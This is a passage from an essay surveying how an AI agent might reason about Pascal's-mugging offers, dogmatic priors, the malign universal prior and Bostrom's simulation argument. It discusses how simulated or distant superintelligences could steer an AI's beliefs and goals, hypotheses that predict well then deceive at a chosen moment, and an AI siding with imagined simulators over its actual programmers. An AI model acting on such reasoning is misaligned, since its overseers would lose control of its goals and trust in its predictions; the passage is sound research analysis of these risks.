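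Yudkowsky would rather have the agent reconsider its prior. If it gave a hypothesis a probability of 10^-100 and then sees evidence that favours the hypothesis by 10^10 to one, the agent should suspect that 10^-100 was a mistake, because an agent with well-calibrated credences should almost never see such evidence. A perfect Bayesian reasoner cannot revise its prior in this way. Yudkowsky defends the revision for agents with limited computing power, which haven't worked out everything their beliefs imply, but admits that he has not fully specified how an AI would do it.

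A leverage penalty on its own also leaves the sum infinite. If the agent assigns a probability of exactly 1/N to every offer to save N lives, each offer is worth one life in expectation, and there are infinitely many values of N. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, giving a world with N people and a description of K bits a probability of about 2^-K/N. Each world is then worth about 2^-K lives in expectation. If no description is the beginning of another, these values add up to at most one.

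This makes the arithmetic work, but a prior is supposed to be about what is true, and a sum being infinite without the penalty isn't evidence about that. Yudkowsky asks what reality would have to be like for the combined penalty to be correct. His best answer is a multiverse that contains every computable world, in which simpler worlds have a larger share of reality and each world's share is divided among everything in it. He calls what is divided "magical reality fluid" to signal his confusion about it. His main support is that probabilities in quantum mechanics seem to behave similarly. This is weak evidence, and without something better, the leverage penalty looks more like a rule for making decisions than a belief about the world.

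### Giving strange worlds a credence of zero

The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that an agent whose credences only shrink as the stakes grow may still take some long shots. If the mugger claims that he can do infinite harm, no positive credence is small enough to justify refusing, so the dogmatic agent has to be certain that he can't.

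A designer could build in such certainty as an axiom that the world is as it seems. Bayes' rule shows what this does to learning. After the AI observes E, its credence in a hypothesis H should be

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the AI starts with a credence of 10^-30 that it can create new universes, and then makes an observation that is 10^40 times more likely if it can. The odds are now about ten billion to one that it can. But if P(H) is zero, the posterior is zero however large P(E | H) is, and it stays zero after every later observation. If an AI gave simulation a prior of zero and simulators then rearranged the stars to spell out a greeting, it would attribute the message to faulty cameras or a prank by aliens. If it had also given all explanations of that sort a prior of zero, P(E) would be zero and the posterior would be undefined.

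Bostrom's chapter *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of an AI that assigns zero probability to an infinite universe. It would reject every cosmological theory that implied one, no matter what astronomers found. Bostrom worries that such an AI could be competent in every other respect, so it might still be able to take over the world and then use it foolishly. An AI whose prior made it bad at everything would be too weak to do much harm.

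Priors can contain such axioms without anyone intending it. Bostrom mentions that many priors in the literature, including the usual complexity prior, give zero probability to any uncomputable universe. Schmidhuber's speed prior gives zero probability to any universe that lasts forever.

The axiom might also arise without a designer. Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, gives two ways an AI could become immune to the suggestion that it is in a simulation. Its makers might program in their own belief that the world is real, or the AI might evolve and find it useful to act as though it were not simulated. Nelson calls the immunity irrational in both cases, because such AIs would on average achieve more of their goals if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. This is true only if enough simulators treat AIs according to how they act. If none do, an AI loses nothing by being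 sure that it isn't simulated, although it may still lose a great deal by being sure that it knows all of physics.

### How likely physics is to be wrong

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use his mistake in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) as an example of a calculation that failed because the theory behind it was incomplete. An AI that had taken the physics of Kelvin's day as an axiom could never have learned about nuclear energy.

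Ord and colleagues were writing about catastrophes that scientists had declared extremely unlikely. A calculation of this kind gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times higher than the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

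"Probing the Improbable" argues that a one in a thousand chance of error is not excessive. It cites an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription.

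Physicists make mistakes as well. One analysis put the risk that a particle collider at Brookhaven would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. It needed about 30 steps to get there, and with only a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the safety argument. It relied on the fact that the Earth has survived so far, but observers will find that their planet has survived even in a universe where most planets don't. (Once they had corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower.)

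The claim that a paperclip maximizer can make only about 10^53 paperclips also rests on a long argument, which depends on the speed of light, the expansion of space and the impossibility of making matter from nothing. Ord and colleagues allow that the hard sciences may be more reliable than other fields, and independent arguments for the same limit would reduce the chance that they all fail. Even so, a one-in-a-thousand chance that something in this argument is wrong seems reasonable. If so, the AI in the earlier table, which was 99.99999999% sure of known physics, set its probability of error about ten million times too low.

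This sets a floor under the AI's credence that it is wrong about physics, but not under its credence in any particular alternative. Much of that one in a thousand belongs to modest errors, such as the AI being able to reach twice as much matter as it thought, or half as much. The rest has to cover every other way the AI could be wrong about physics. At most a thousand mutually exclusive worlds can each have a credence of one in a million within that one in a thousand, and one could describe endlessly many strange worlds. So whatever floor one picks, nearly all of them must have credences far below it. Yudkowsky gives the mugger much the same answer. He admits that he makes mistakes, but he can't raise the probability of every strange claim for that reason, because the probabilities would then add up to more than one.

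Ord and colleagues think that dropping a pencil, or any other act with no plausible way of destroying the world, is just as likely to be disastrous as not doing it, so the expected losses balance out. The collider catastrophes they discuss are different because physicists had already proposed specific ways they might happen.

The floor does matter for acts that would help in many richer worlds at once. Suppose that if known physics is wrong, there is one chance in a thousand that the AI can make at least 10^65 paperclips. Its credence in having this opportunity is then one in a million, which gives an expected value of at least 10^59 paperclips, a million times more than the apparent world. This is a strong reason to study physics before using up all the iron, but a much weaker reason to give resources to one particular simulator, who exists in only a tiny fraction of those worlds.

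### Mixing priors

A designer could also give the AI a mixture of many priors, so that it can still learn a truth that some of them exclude. If the mixture gives prior P₁ a weight of *a*₁, prior P₂ a weight of *a*₂ and so on, its credence in a world *w* is

P(*w*) = *a*₁P₁(*w*) + *a*₂P₂(*w*) + …

In a mixture of priors, a world gets zero credence only if every prior with positive weight gives it zero, so one dogmatic prior does little harm. With a thousand priors of equal weight, the AI's credence in the true world is at least a thousandth of the highest credence any of them gives it, and ten bits of evidence make up the difference. This fits Bostrom's view, in *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, that a superintelligence with plenty of data would probably reach very similar conclusions from any of a wide range of priors that aren't too extreme.

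Mixing priors can defeat the discount, because one prior that gives simulators enough credence can outweigh all the priors that discount them severely. In the last row of the earlier table, the simulators were worth 10^78 paperclips in expectation. Suppose the designer gives the credences in that table a weight of one in a million and gives the rest to a prior that rules simulators out. The simulators are still worth 10^72 paperclips, far more than the 10^53 at home. To make the AI prefer the paperclips at home, the designer would have to reduce the weight on the table's credences below 10^-25.

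A weight that small does not seriously hinder learning, because about 83 bits of evidence can overcome it, the amount in 83 tosses of a fair coin. For stakes of this size, the designer can therefore choose a discount that keeps the AI making paperclips but that strong evidence can still remove.

The two aims conflict when the stakes are so large that no possible evidence could overcome the discount they require. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of human experience could never favour one hypothesis over another by more than about 10^(10^26) to one. A superintelligence would observe far more, but it would still need something like 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome a discount that offsets a googolplex paperclips. If the AI's utility has no upper limit, De Blanc's proof still applies to a mixture that gives any positive weight to a complexity prior, because reducing every credence by the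 same factor leaves an infinite sum infinite.

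## Simulators who try to shape an agent's predictions

So far, simulators have mattered because of what they might give a paperclip maximizer, but some might instead want to control what an AI believes. If they can work out how the AI reasons, they can make their simulation the best explanation of everything it has seen, and then mislead it when they choose. This could happen even to an AI with no interest in enormous payoffs, so designers have a separate reason to want it to discount simulation hypotheses.

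Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in 2016 about the universal prior, the complexity prior used in Solomonoff induction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) filled in the steps and added rough numbers. A prior is "malign" if agents with other goals control a substantial part of its predictions.

Suppose the paperclip maximizer wants to predict what its camera will show next. A program that predicts this needs a correct theory of physics, but it also has to find the camera in the universe it computes and turn the state of the sensor into pixels.

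Xu considers several programs that would predict what a certain person types. One simulates the person's surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning. Only a program's length counts, and the program for the whole universe may well be shorter than the one for the Earth alone, because the universe's starting conditions are simpler. A program that computes a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, could be shorter still.

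Xu compares this to an invented programming language in which programmers have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and tell the computer to run it. Any safeguards in the invented language would be useless, because nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

### How a simulated world becomes the best explanation

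The argument starts from the claim that very simple worlds contain intelligent life. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbors are on, and programmers have written the game in as few as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could describe a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and that 2 more could describe how to read a signal from the grid. His total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The 8 bytes are little more than a hunch, and he says the whole world could take anywhere from 10 to 1,000 bytes.

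Some of the inhabitants must also want influence in other worlds. Xu expects agents with goals to seek resources, and they could get some by swaying somebody else's decision about which program to write and run, so that this person builds an AI with their goals. Few of them need to care about this, because if only one civilization in a thousand tries it, that adds just 10 bits to the description.

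They would then have to find decisions worth influencing. An advanced civilization might discover that its physics is simple and infer that its behavior affects the universal prior. It could simulate many other civilizations to learn which rely on such a prior, and for what. It would also look for places in its world that a short program might read. In the Game of Life, one candidate is a cell near the starting pattern, since its position takes few bits to specify.

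Finally, the program that contains the simulators competes with the honest hypothesis, which computes the AI's universe and reads the camera directly. The honest program must specify the camera among everything in that universe, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. The simulators choose from a much shorter list, because they care only about places where somebody uses the prior to make an important decision.

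The simulators would predict the camera accurately for as long as it suited them and then show the AI something false. Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later gives false predictions need not be longer than one that always predicts well. The program contains the laws of a simple world, and the inhabitants of that world think of the deception themselves, so it doesn't have to be written into the program.

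### The two hypotheses in bits

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a comparison by Wei Dai in which the simulators' universe has the same laws of physics as the AI's. The invented numbers below use the same simplification, so the simulators gain nothing from simpler physics.

| What the program has to specify | Honest hypothesis | Simulators' hypothesis |
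|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 800 bits | 800 bits |
| Starting conditions of the base world | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Inhabitants who try this, and where to read their signal | 0 bits | 40 bits |
| Which camera to read or imitate | 500 bits | 300 bits |
| Total | 1,500 bits | 1,340 bits |

The simulators' hypothesis is 160 bits shorter, so it starts out 2^160 (about 10^48) times as probable as the honest one. Both hypotheses predict the same pictures until the simulators interfere, so looking through the camera doesn't change the odds before then.

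The simulator hypothesis is more probable here because it needs 200 fewer bits to locate the camera and only 40 more bits for everything else. If it needed only 20 fewer bits to locate the camera, the honest hypothesis would be 20 bits shorter overall and about a million times as probable.

Xu's own estimates don't settle which case is more realistic. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many versions of the universal prior, and simulators would concentrate on versions in which their own world has a short program. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these give the simulators an advantage of 30 to 40 bits, which would barely offset the bits counted against them in the table.

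The rest of the saving has to come from how rarely anyone uses such a prior. Xu thinks this saving is large, since the AI would need at least a megabyte of observations to establish that it was using the prior for an important decision. But a short program can print a very long file, so the length of the observations doesn't measure how improbable they are.

As commenters on Wyeth's post discuss, Solomonoff induction's total expected prediction error can't exceed roughly the length of the best hypothesis, here 1,500 bits. That limits how much error the simulators can cause, but they can still choose when to cause it. A first deception would use up only about 160 of those bits, and if it persuaded the AI to run a dangerous program, the AI might not get to learn from the mistake. The danger is much smaller for an AI that gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover.

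### Distant superintelligences

Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) describes a version that doesn't rely on program lengths. A distant superintelligence simulates many AIs that our AI can't distinguish from itself. Our AI concludes that it is probably one of them, and the superintelligence decides what is true in the simulation.

Such manipulation is most dangerous for an AI whose goals refer to the causes of what it observes. Suppose its designers tell it to do what its programmers really want. It detects keystrokes, infers that programmers typed them, and tries to work out what they meant. If it thinks a superintelligence is simulating it, it will conclude that the keystrokes most likely come from whatever the superintelligence put there, so the superintelligence can choose what the "programmers" want. A paperclip maximizer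 with a fixed goal isn't open to this attack, though false predictions could still mislead it.

Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about what causes its observations.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care what happens here and to use a logical decision theory, in which they choose as though their choice also determined what our AI predicts about them.
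- Beliefs about its environment can subvert its goals.

Our AI's own model of the superintelligence does the damage, without any contact between the two. The superintelligence would prefer that we believe in the simulations without its having to run them, but it would willingly run them if a modest amount of computing could win it every galaxy our AI might reach. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, agrees that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to Christiano's reasoning and offers a more general argument instead.

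Yudkowsky's remedy is for designers to try to stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, unless they are building it to act entirely on its own authority. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* extends the ban to all aliens, on the grounds that no known task requires a more limited AI to consider them. It acknowledges that a capable AI would naturally think about aliens, for instance when wondering why we see none. Yudkowsky also favors safety checks that depend on something the AI senses directly, such as a switch humans can press. A superintelligence can change the AI's theory of who is pressing the switch, but not whether the AI senses the press.

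To enforce such a ban, designers would have to recognize the forbidden topic inside the AI. With a universal prior, the hypotheses are programs, and no general procedure can determine what every program will compute. Designers also can't delete every program that contains intelligent life, because that would remove the hypothesis that correctly describes our world, which includes humans.

It might be easier to have the AI act as if it were not simulated, whatever it believes. If it is outside a simulation, it then does what its actual programmers want, and the superintelligence gains nothing by running copies of it. A commenter on Wyeth's post similarly argues that simulators have a reason to influence a prior only if the AI would respond. Another replies that the AI can't ignore its own beliefs, and that a malign hypothesis looks to the AI like an ordinary belief about the world. That reply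 is good if the AI chooses each act by its current credences, but weaker if its designers fixed the policy beforehand.

### Obstacles for the simulators

Simulating other civilizations takes enormous computing power, which the simulators could instead use for things they value at home. Xu replies that the computing required is roughly fixed while there are many worlds to influence, and that a world rich in computing power could easily simulate a poorer one. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the simulators would have to understand the AI's prior well enough to control it, using less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A commenter answers that algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ in efficiency, so such a gap would be normal. The gap would still have to be large enough for simulators to predict one AI's observations in convincing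 detail.

The simulators also can't see how an outside program reads their world. A critic gives an example in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Suppose the simulators know everything about the program except its 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, and nothing in their world is evidence for one over another, so their guesses will be no better than chance, however intelligent they are.

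Christiano replies that the simulators could try several possibilities at once. They could write their message in star-sized clumps of matter, in collisions of unprecedented energy and in front of a quadrillion cameras, and only a small fraction of the possible programs would need to read any of these. The honest hypothesis is also complex. If our physics were the Game of Life, the data on a hard drive would be a random-looking configuration of cells moving across the grid, and a program would need many extra instructions to read it. I find this reply convincing because the simulators' message only has to be easier to read than the data from one particular camera on Earth.

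Simulators with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu thinks a single world may dominate, because the prior falls so steeply with complexity. If instead a hundred equally simple worlds competed over the same decision, each could try to influence it only 1% of the time. Christiano expects competing civilizations to strike bargains early on, but Wyeth doubts this would be easy, since they might find it hard to reason about one another. In the camera example, even a rough balance would not protect the AI, because the honest hypothesis would determine its prediction only if the opposing simulators balanced to within about one part in 10^48.

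An AI may have less reason to fear interference as time passes. The hypothesis that it is in such a simulation has to specify when the simulators interfere, and Wyeth argues that moments with a short description become rarer over time. An AI that has lived through many of these moments without interference should eventually conclude that it isn't in this kind of simulation. Dai suggests that simulators could avoid this by stopping each simulation soon after they interfere and using the computer to start a new one from the AI's latest state, so that there would always be many simulated AIs that hadn't yet seen anything odd. Wyeth accepts that the fear of interference could affect an AI for many years, particularly around important decisions.

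Wyeth used to reject the argument that the universal prior is malign, because an AI with good reason to think it is simulated ought to take this seriously. He now thinks the prior has a real flaw. It doesn't lead an AI to expect that it is running on a computer, so the AI is inappropriately surprised to find itself inside a robot and looks for an explanation. He compares this to arguing "I think, therefore God exists". Even so, the simulators need a simple world where life evolves quickly, a great deal of computing power and a strong interest in other universes, and he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

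### Whether real learners resemble the ideal

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the prior as an attempt to satisfy two plausible requirements about computability, and shows that the attempt fails. He also criticizes the idea that the prior can serve as a theoretical ideal for machine learning. If he is right, we can learn less about real systems from a flaw in the universal prior than Christiano's argument suggests.

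Defenders of the universal prior usually say that computers can approximate it, and that versions based on different programming languages will agree given enough data. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these claims are in tension, because the approximations need not converge as the ideal versions do. So a designer can't assume that data will eventually correct a choice of language that favors the simulators. As a defense, Xu suggests making the choice depend on very precise details of our history, so that simulators would have to reproduce that history before they knew which version to aim at.

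A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers an inductor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. A computer could run it in principle, and it has a similar limit on its total error. Another commenter points out that the time limit would usually exclude any program that computes our whole universe, so the inductor wouldn't consider the honest hypothesis. The best remaining program might be an efficient learner with goals of its own, which could save its errors for an important moment just as the simulators could. A speed prior, which penalizes long running times, is also attractive because life takes a long time to evolve and study other universes, but Xu thinks the prior might still favor a world with very fast inhabitants.

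Xu also reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, whose training makes some patterns easier to learn than others and so acts as a prior. This analogy doesn't establish that a trained network represents anything like the simulators' world.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thinks the danger is much more general. In a review of Xu's post, she tells a story about a being who wakes up in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards say they have summoned this "Holy One" to save their world. The Holy One soon understands that world's physics, but can't explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It works out that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. It concludes that such a civilization is its real summoner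 and sets out to please that civilization.

According to Kosoy, any AI could make this mistake if it prefers simple explanations, can reason about which civilizations exist in other universes, and is "cartesian", meaning that its hypotheses are about its own observations and actions. One commenter can't imagine being more than 95% confident in such reasoning. Kosoy asks us to suppose that the reasoning explained the exact values of physical constants and nothing else did. The commenter also suggests having the AI stop and consult humans when its motives conflict. Kosoy replies that an AI that stops for every tiny conflict will never do anything. An AI that tolerates some conflict will side with the simulators, she says, because their hypothesis seems astronomically more probable.

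### Hypotheses without a point of view

Kosoy's solution is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework she developed with Alexander Appel in which a hypothesis describes the universe without giving the agent a special place in it. Each hypothesis consists of a set Φ of possible physical states and a joint belief Θ about those states and the outputs of computations.

The computations are programs whose results the agent may not know, and they include the agent's own source code. Θ links them to physics. For example, it might contain the belief that a lamp is probably on if a certain program prints 1. Θ is a set of probability distributions, not a single one, and the agent judges a policy by the worst of them. If *f* is the agent's loss, meaning how bad things are by its own lights, its expected loss is

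Θ(*f*) = max θ(*f*), over all θ in Θ

where θ(*f*) is the expected loss according to one distribution.

A procedure called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe's physical state would be different if the program's output were different. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the program prints 1 or 0. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program prints 1, and 0.2 if it prints 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so there is at least a 70% chance that the universe runs the program. The method needs sets of distributions because with a single distribution, nearly every program would count as running everywhere. The agent locates itself in the universe by finding where its own source code runs.

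A physicalist hypothesis doesn't have to print what the camera shows, so it doesn't have to specify which camera to read or imitate. In the table, this removes 500 bits from the honest hypothesis and 300 from the simulators'. The bits for reading the simulators' signal also drop out, which leaves both hypotheses at about 1,000 bits and eliminates the lead the simulators got from imitating an observer. But if their world had laws 50 bits shorter than ours, they would presumably still be 50 bits ahead. Physicalism also doesn't show that simulations are rare.

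Physicalism also fixes a more mundane problem. A Cartesian agent can describe "the camera goes black" briefly, so it takes few extra bits to add that the laws of physics change when this happens. The agent therefore can't be confident about what will happen if somebody throws a towel over its camera. For a physicalist agent, a towel on a camera is a complicated arrangement of matter with no special role in physics, so tying a change in the laws to it takes many more bits.

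However, the framework only allows an agent to have goals about which computations the universe runs and what they output. To want diamonds, for instance, the agent would have to value computations that simulate the physics that defines a diamond. A paperclip maximizer of this kind would presumably value virtual paperclips as much as physical ones.

A stronger restriction is that running more computations can never make things worse. The destruction of the universe is therefore the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never be bad, whatever happens in it. This suits a paperclip maximizer, since an extra paperclip is never bad by its standards. But an AI meant to prevent suffering could not prefer an empty universe to one full of tortured minds. Kosoy regards the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the framework, and says every solution she knows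 of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

Nobody can yet build an AI on this basis. Kosoy and Appel worked out the basic mathematics for finite sets of states, but did not prove that a physicalist agent would learn better than a cartesian one. Kosoy reviewed the work a year later and had found no new problems, but had made little progress on the open ones. She also thinks a cartesian AI might learn to reason like a physicalist by adopting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent. That agent would have its own goals, though, so the AI could avoid the simulators' influence and still take its predictions from an agent it shouldn't trust.

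## How likely an agent should think it is that it is simulated

A paperclip maximizer that doesn't use a universal prior can still come to suspect that it is in a simulation by estimating what fraction of the minds in its position are simulated. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument makes this reasoning precise for human minds, and most of it also applies to AIs.

### Counting simulated minds

Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman once it has reached technological maturity. He assumes that a suitable computer program can be conscious, and that a posthuman civilization could use a tiny part of its computing power to run enormous numbers of "ancestor simulations", which re-create the lives of people before that stage. He concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

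- Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
- Almost all minds with experiences like ours are simulated.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, sets out the formula behind this. Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilizations that survive, *f*ᵢ the fraction of survivors interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of minds like ours that are simulated is then

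*f*ₛᵢₘ = *f*ₚ*f*ᵢN / (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢN + 1)

The 1 stands for each civilization's original history. The average population of a history cancels out because the formula assumes it is the same for real and simulated histories.

Bostrom estimated that simulating all of human history, in just enough detail to convince the people inside, would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could do about 10^42 operations a second. Even at the higher estimate, it could run a billion histories in about 17 minutes. Suppose one civilization in a thousand survives long enough to run such simulations, one survivor in a thousand is interested in running them, and each interested civilization runs a billion on average (N). Then *f*ₚ*f*ᵢN is 1,000, and 1,000 out of every 1,001 minds with human experiences, or 99.9%, are simulated.

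The formula can be very inaccurate if the civilizations that run simulations are unusually small. In Carlsmith's example, a civilization of ten people runs a thousand simulations of ten people each, while a civilization of a billion people runs none. By the formula, 500 out of 501 people are simulated, but the true figure is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and Kulczycki later proposed ways to correct this error. If there were a billion simulations for each interested civilization, the difference in population would have to be extreme to change the conclusion.

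Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that posthuman civilizations would refuse to run ancestor simulations because doing so would endanger them. The people in a simulation may run simulations of their own, whose inhabitants may do the same, and the computers in the base world have to support every layer. If those computers have finite power, added layers will eventually overload them, and everyone who depends on them could cease to exist. Simulators might also protect themselves by shutting down any simulation whose inhabitants start running others. So a civilization that doesn't know whether it is simulated has a strong reason not to run simulations.

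This gives cautious civilizations a good reason to abstain, but the argument fails if even a tiny fraction of civilizations run simulations anyway. If one civilization in a thousand survives and N is a billion, half of all minds like ours are simulated even when only one survivor in a million is interested in running simulations. The reason to abstain also weakens as more civilizations act on it. If nobody ran simulations, nobody would be in one, and running them would be safe. Harris mentions that Greene (2020) found a similar instability. A civilization's inclination to run simulations is evidence about whether it is in one, so the expected value of running them keeps shifting.

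### From a fraction to a credence

Suppose the AI learns that 99.9% of minds like its own are simulated. It still needs a reason to be 99.9% confident that *it* is simulated. Bostrom supplies one with an indifference principle:

P(simulated | *f*ₛᵢₘ = x) = x

He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people have it and you know nothing else about your own genes, you should think it 60% likely that you have it.

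An agent that is unsure about the fraction can combine this principle with the three alternatives. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.7 that at least one of the first two is true. They must give at least 0.3 to the third, and the indifference principle then commits them to a credence of about 0.3 or more that they are simulated. Chalmers has suggested a probability of about 25%. Bostrom once suggested around 20%, but now says only that the probability is "substantial".

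Bostrom argues that we can't assume we are an early generation, living before anybody has built the simulations, because simulated people can't tell which generation they are in either. If everybody with experiences like ours guesses that they came before the simulations, almost everybody guesses wrong.

Adam Elga's Dr. Evil case, from 2004, supports the indifference step more directly. Dr. Evil is safe in a fortress on the moon and about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Earth's defenders. They have created a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of his fortress, and the duplicate is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is as likely as not to be the duplicate, which gives him a reason to surrender.

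Dr. Evil becomes unsure only about which person he is. He can keep his other beliefs about the moon, the Earth and its defenders, because he and the duplicate have the same evidence about them. Birch accepts that a duplicate could create this kind of doubt, but only if the match is perfect. If you might be a brain in a vat that sees bananas in a different color, you also have to doubt what color bananas are. A simulation of "human-type" experiences is very unlikely to reproduce any real person's experiences exactly.

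Others reject the indifference principle itself. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, argues that an agent with particular information about whether it has some property should base its credence on that information, not on the proportion of similar agents who have the property. Elga's reasoning also assumes that two minds with the same experiences have the same evidence, which some philosophers deny. On their view, the evidence of an unsimulated AI looking at a piece of iron may include the fact that real iron is there, while its simulated duplicate's evidence includes only the fact that iron seems to be there.

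Carlsmith allows that this view is possible but finds it hard to accept in some cases. Suppose a scientist walks into a white room to press a button that will create a billion simulated people, all with exactly the experiences she is having now. In her place, he would be uncomfortable being confident that he was the original. Now suppose the simulations copy everything in her experience except the random specks of light in her field of vision. If that made her confident again, she would have to lose her confidence on finding a student's note that the specks are now copied too. It seems absurd for so much to depend on the specks, which are no evidence of whether she is simulated.

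The argument therefore doesn't need exact duplicates. Carlsmith applies it to any group of minds that the agent knows it belongs to, so long as the rest of its evidence is equally likely for simulated and unsimulated members. For a paperclip maximizer, the group could be AIs that seem to have been built recently by a young civilization. Evidence that all the simulated AIs in its world want staples might then not help the AI rule out being simulated. A world where the simulated AIs want paperclips and believe that all the simulated ones want something else could be just as likely beforehand. Carlsmith makes the same point about humans who believe that most simulated people are squid-like creatures, though he says it is hard to tell how far such reasoning extends.

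### Trusting the physics but doubting the iron

The estimate of 10^42 operations a second comes from physics, and the AI learned physics by observing a world that it now suspects is simulated. Birch argues that Bostrom's argument depends on an odd kind of selective scepticism. He identifies three claims that can't all be true:

- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computation.
- We have no good evidence about whether our own bodies are physically real.
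- Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs good evidence about computation to show that simulations could be so numerous. He also needs us to lack evidence about our own bodies, because if we had it, we should use it instead of the indifference principle. So he has to deny that we know our bodies at least as well as we know what a planet-sized computer could do, and Birch sees no good reason to deny this.

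Bostrom answers a version of this objection. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computation is reliable, and the original reasoning shows that one of the three alternatives is probably true. So we can accept that conclusion without first knowing whether we are simulated.

Birch replies that this doesn't tell us how confident to be that we are simulated. He changes the DNA example so that only people *without* the sequence are reliably told how common it is. You hear that 60% of people have it. If you have it, the figure could be far too high or too low, so you no longer have to be at least 60% confident that you do. Similarly, the AI's evidence that simulations take little computing power is reliable if the AI is unsimulated, but might be worthless if it is simulated. This is a serious problem for an argument that begins with the computing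 power of planets.

Carlsmith avoids the problem by making no assumption about computing power. Let R be the number of simulated minds for each unsimulated one in the relevant group. The indifference step still implies that

P(not simulated and R) = P(R) / (R + 1)

If the AI has a credence of 0.2 that R is 999,999, it can assign a probability of only one in five million to being an *unsimulated* AI in such a world. This holds whatever it thinks about the physics of computation. The equation only rules out certain combinations of beliefs, so an AI that violates it can revise its beliefs in several ways. The table shows Carlsmith's rough illustrations.

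| Credences | Not simulated | Most minds like it are simulated | Simulations are as cheap as physics suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before considering the argument | about 100% | 20% | 99% |
| Accept that it may be simulated | 80% | 20% | 99% |
| Deny that most such minds are simulated | about 100% | about 0% | 99% |
| Accept that it may be simulated, and doubt the physics too | 64% | 16% | 80% |
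| Keep what it would believe if unsimulated | about 0% | about 100% | about 100% |

A designer who wants the AI to discount simulations through its credences would have it deny that most such minds are simulated. Carlsmith thinks this looks dogmatic. It is as if the scientist in the white room concluded that her button must be broken because otherwise she would probably be simulated. This denial would also distort the AI's predictions about ordinary events. An AI planning to run a billion simulations of young AIs would have to be almost certain that its plan would fail.

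The bottom row comes from an argument by Thomas (2021), which Carlsmith examines. Suppose that if the AI is unsimulated, there is a 99% chance that R is zero and a 1% chance that R is a billion. By the indifference step, the AI is a billion times as likely to be simulated in a world where R is a billion as to be unsimulated in one. That makes it ten million times as likely to be simulated in such a world as to be unsimulated in any world, so it should be virtually certain that it is simulated. This resembles Pascal's mugging, but with a huge number of minds, instead of a huge payoff, outweighing a small probability.

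Carlsmith replies that the AI doesn't have to keep the 1%. It can reduce its credence that it is unsimulated in a world full of simulations to almost nothing, without changing its credence that it is unsimulated in a world without them. The simulation argument requires it to change some of its credences anyway, and it doesn't have to keep the ratio of 99 to 1. So even if every step in the argument is correct, it doesn't settle how confident the AI should be that it is simulated.

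The simulation argument gives an AI a better reason for doubt than ordinary scepticism does. Carlsmith points out that the argument's indifference step compares minds within a world where most minds are simulated, and that we have some empirical reason to think such worlds are possible. The step doesn't determine how likely a world with a single brain in a vat is relative to a world with none, so an AI can give the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis as low a prior as it likes and still have to take simulations seriously.

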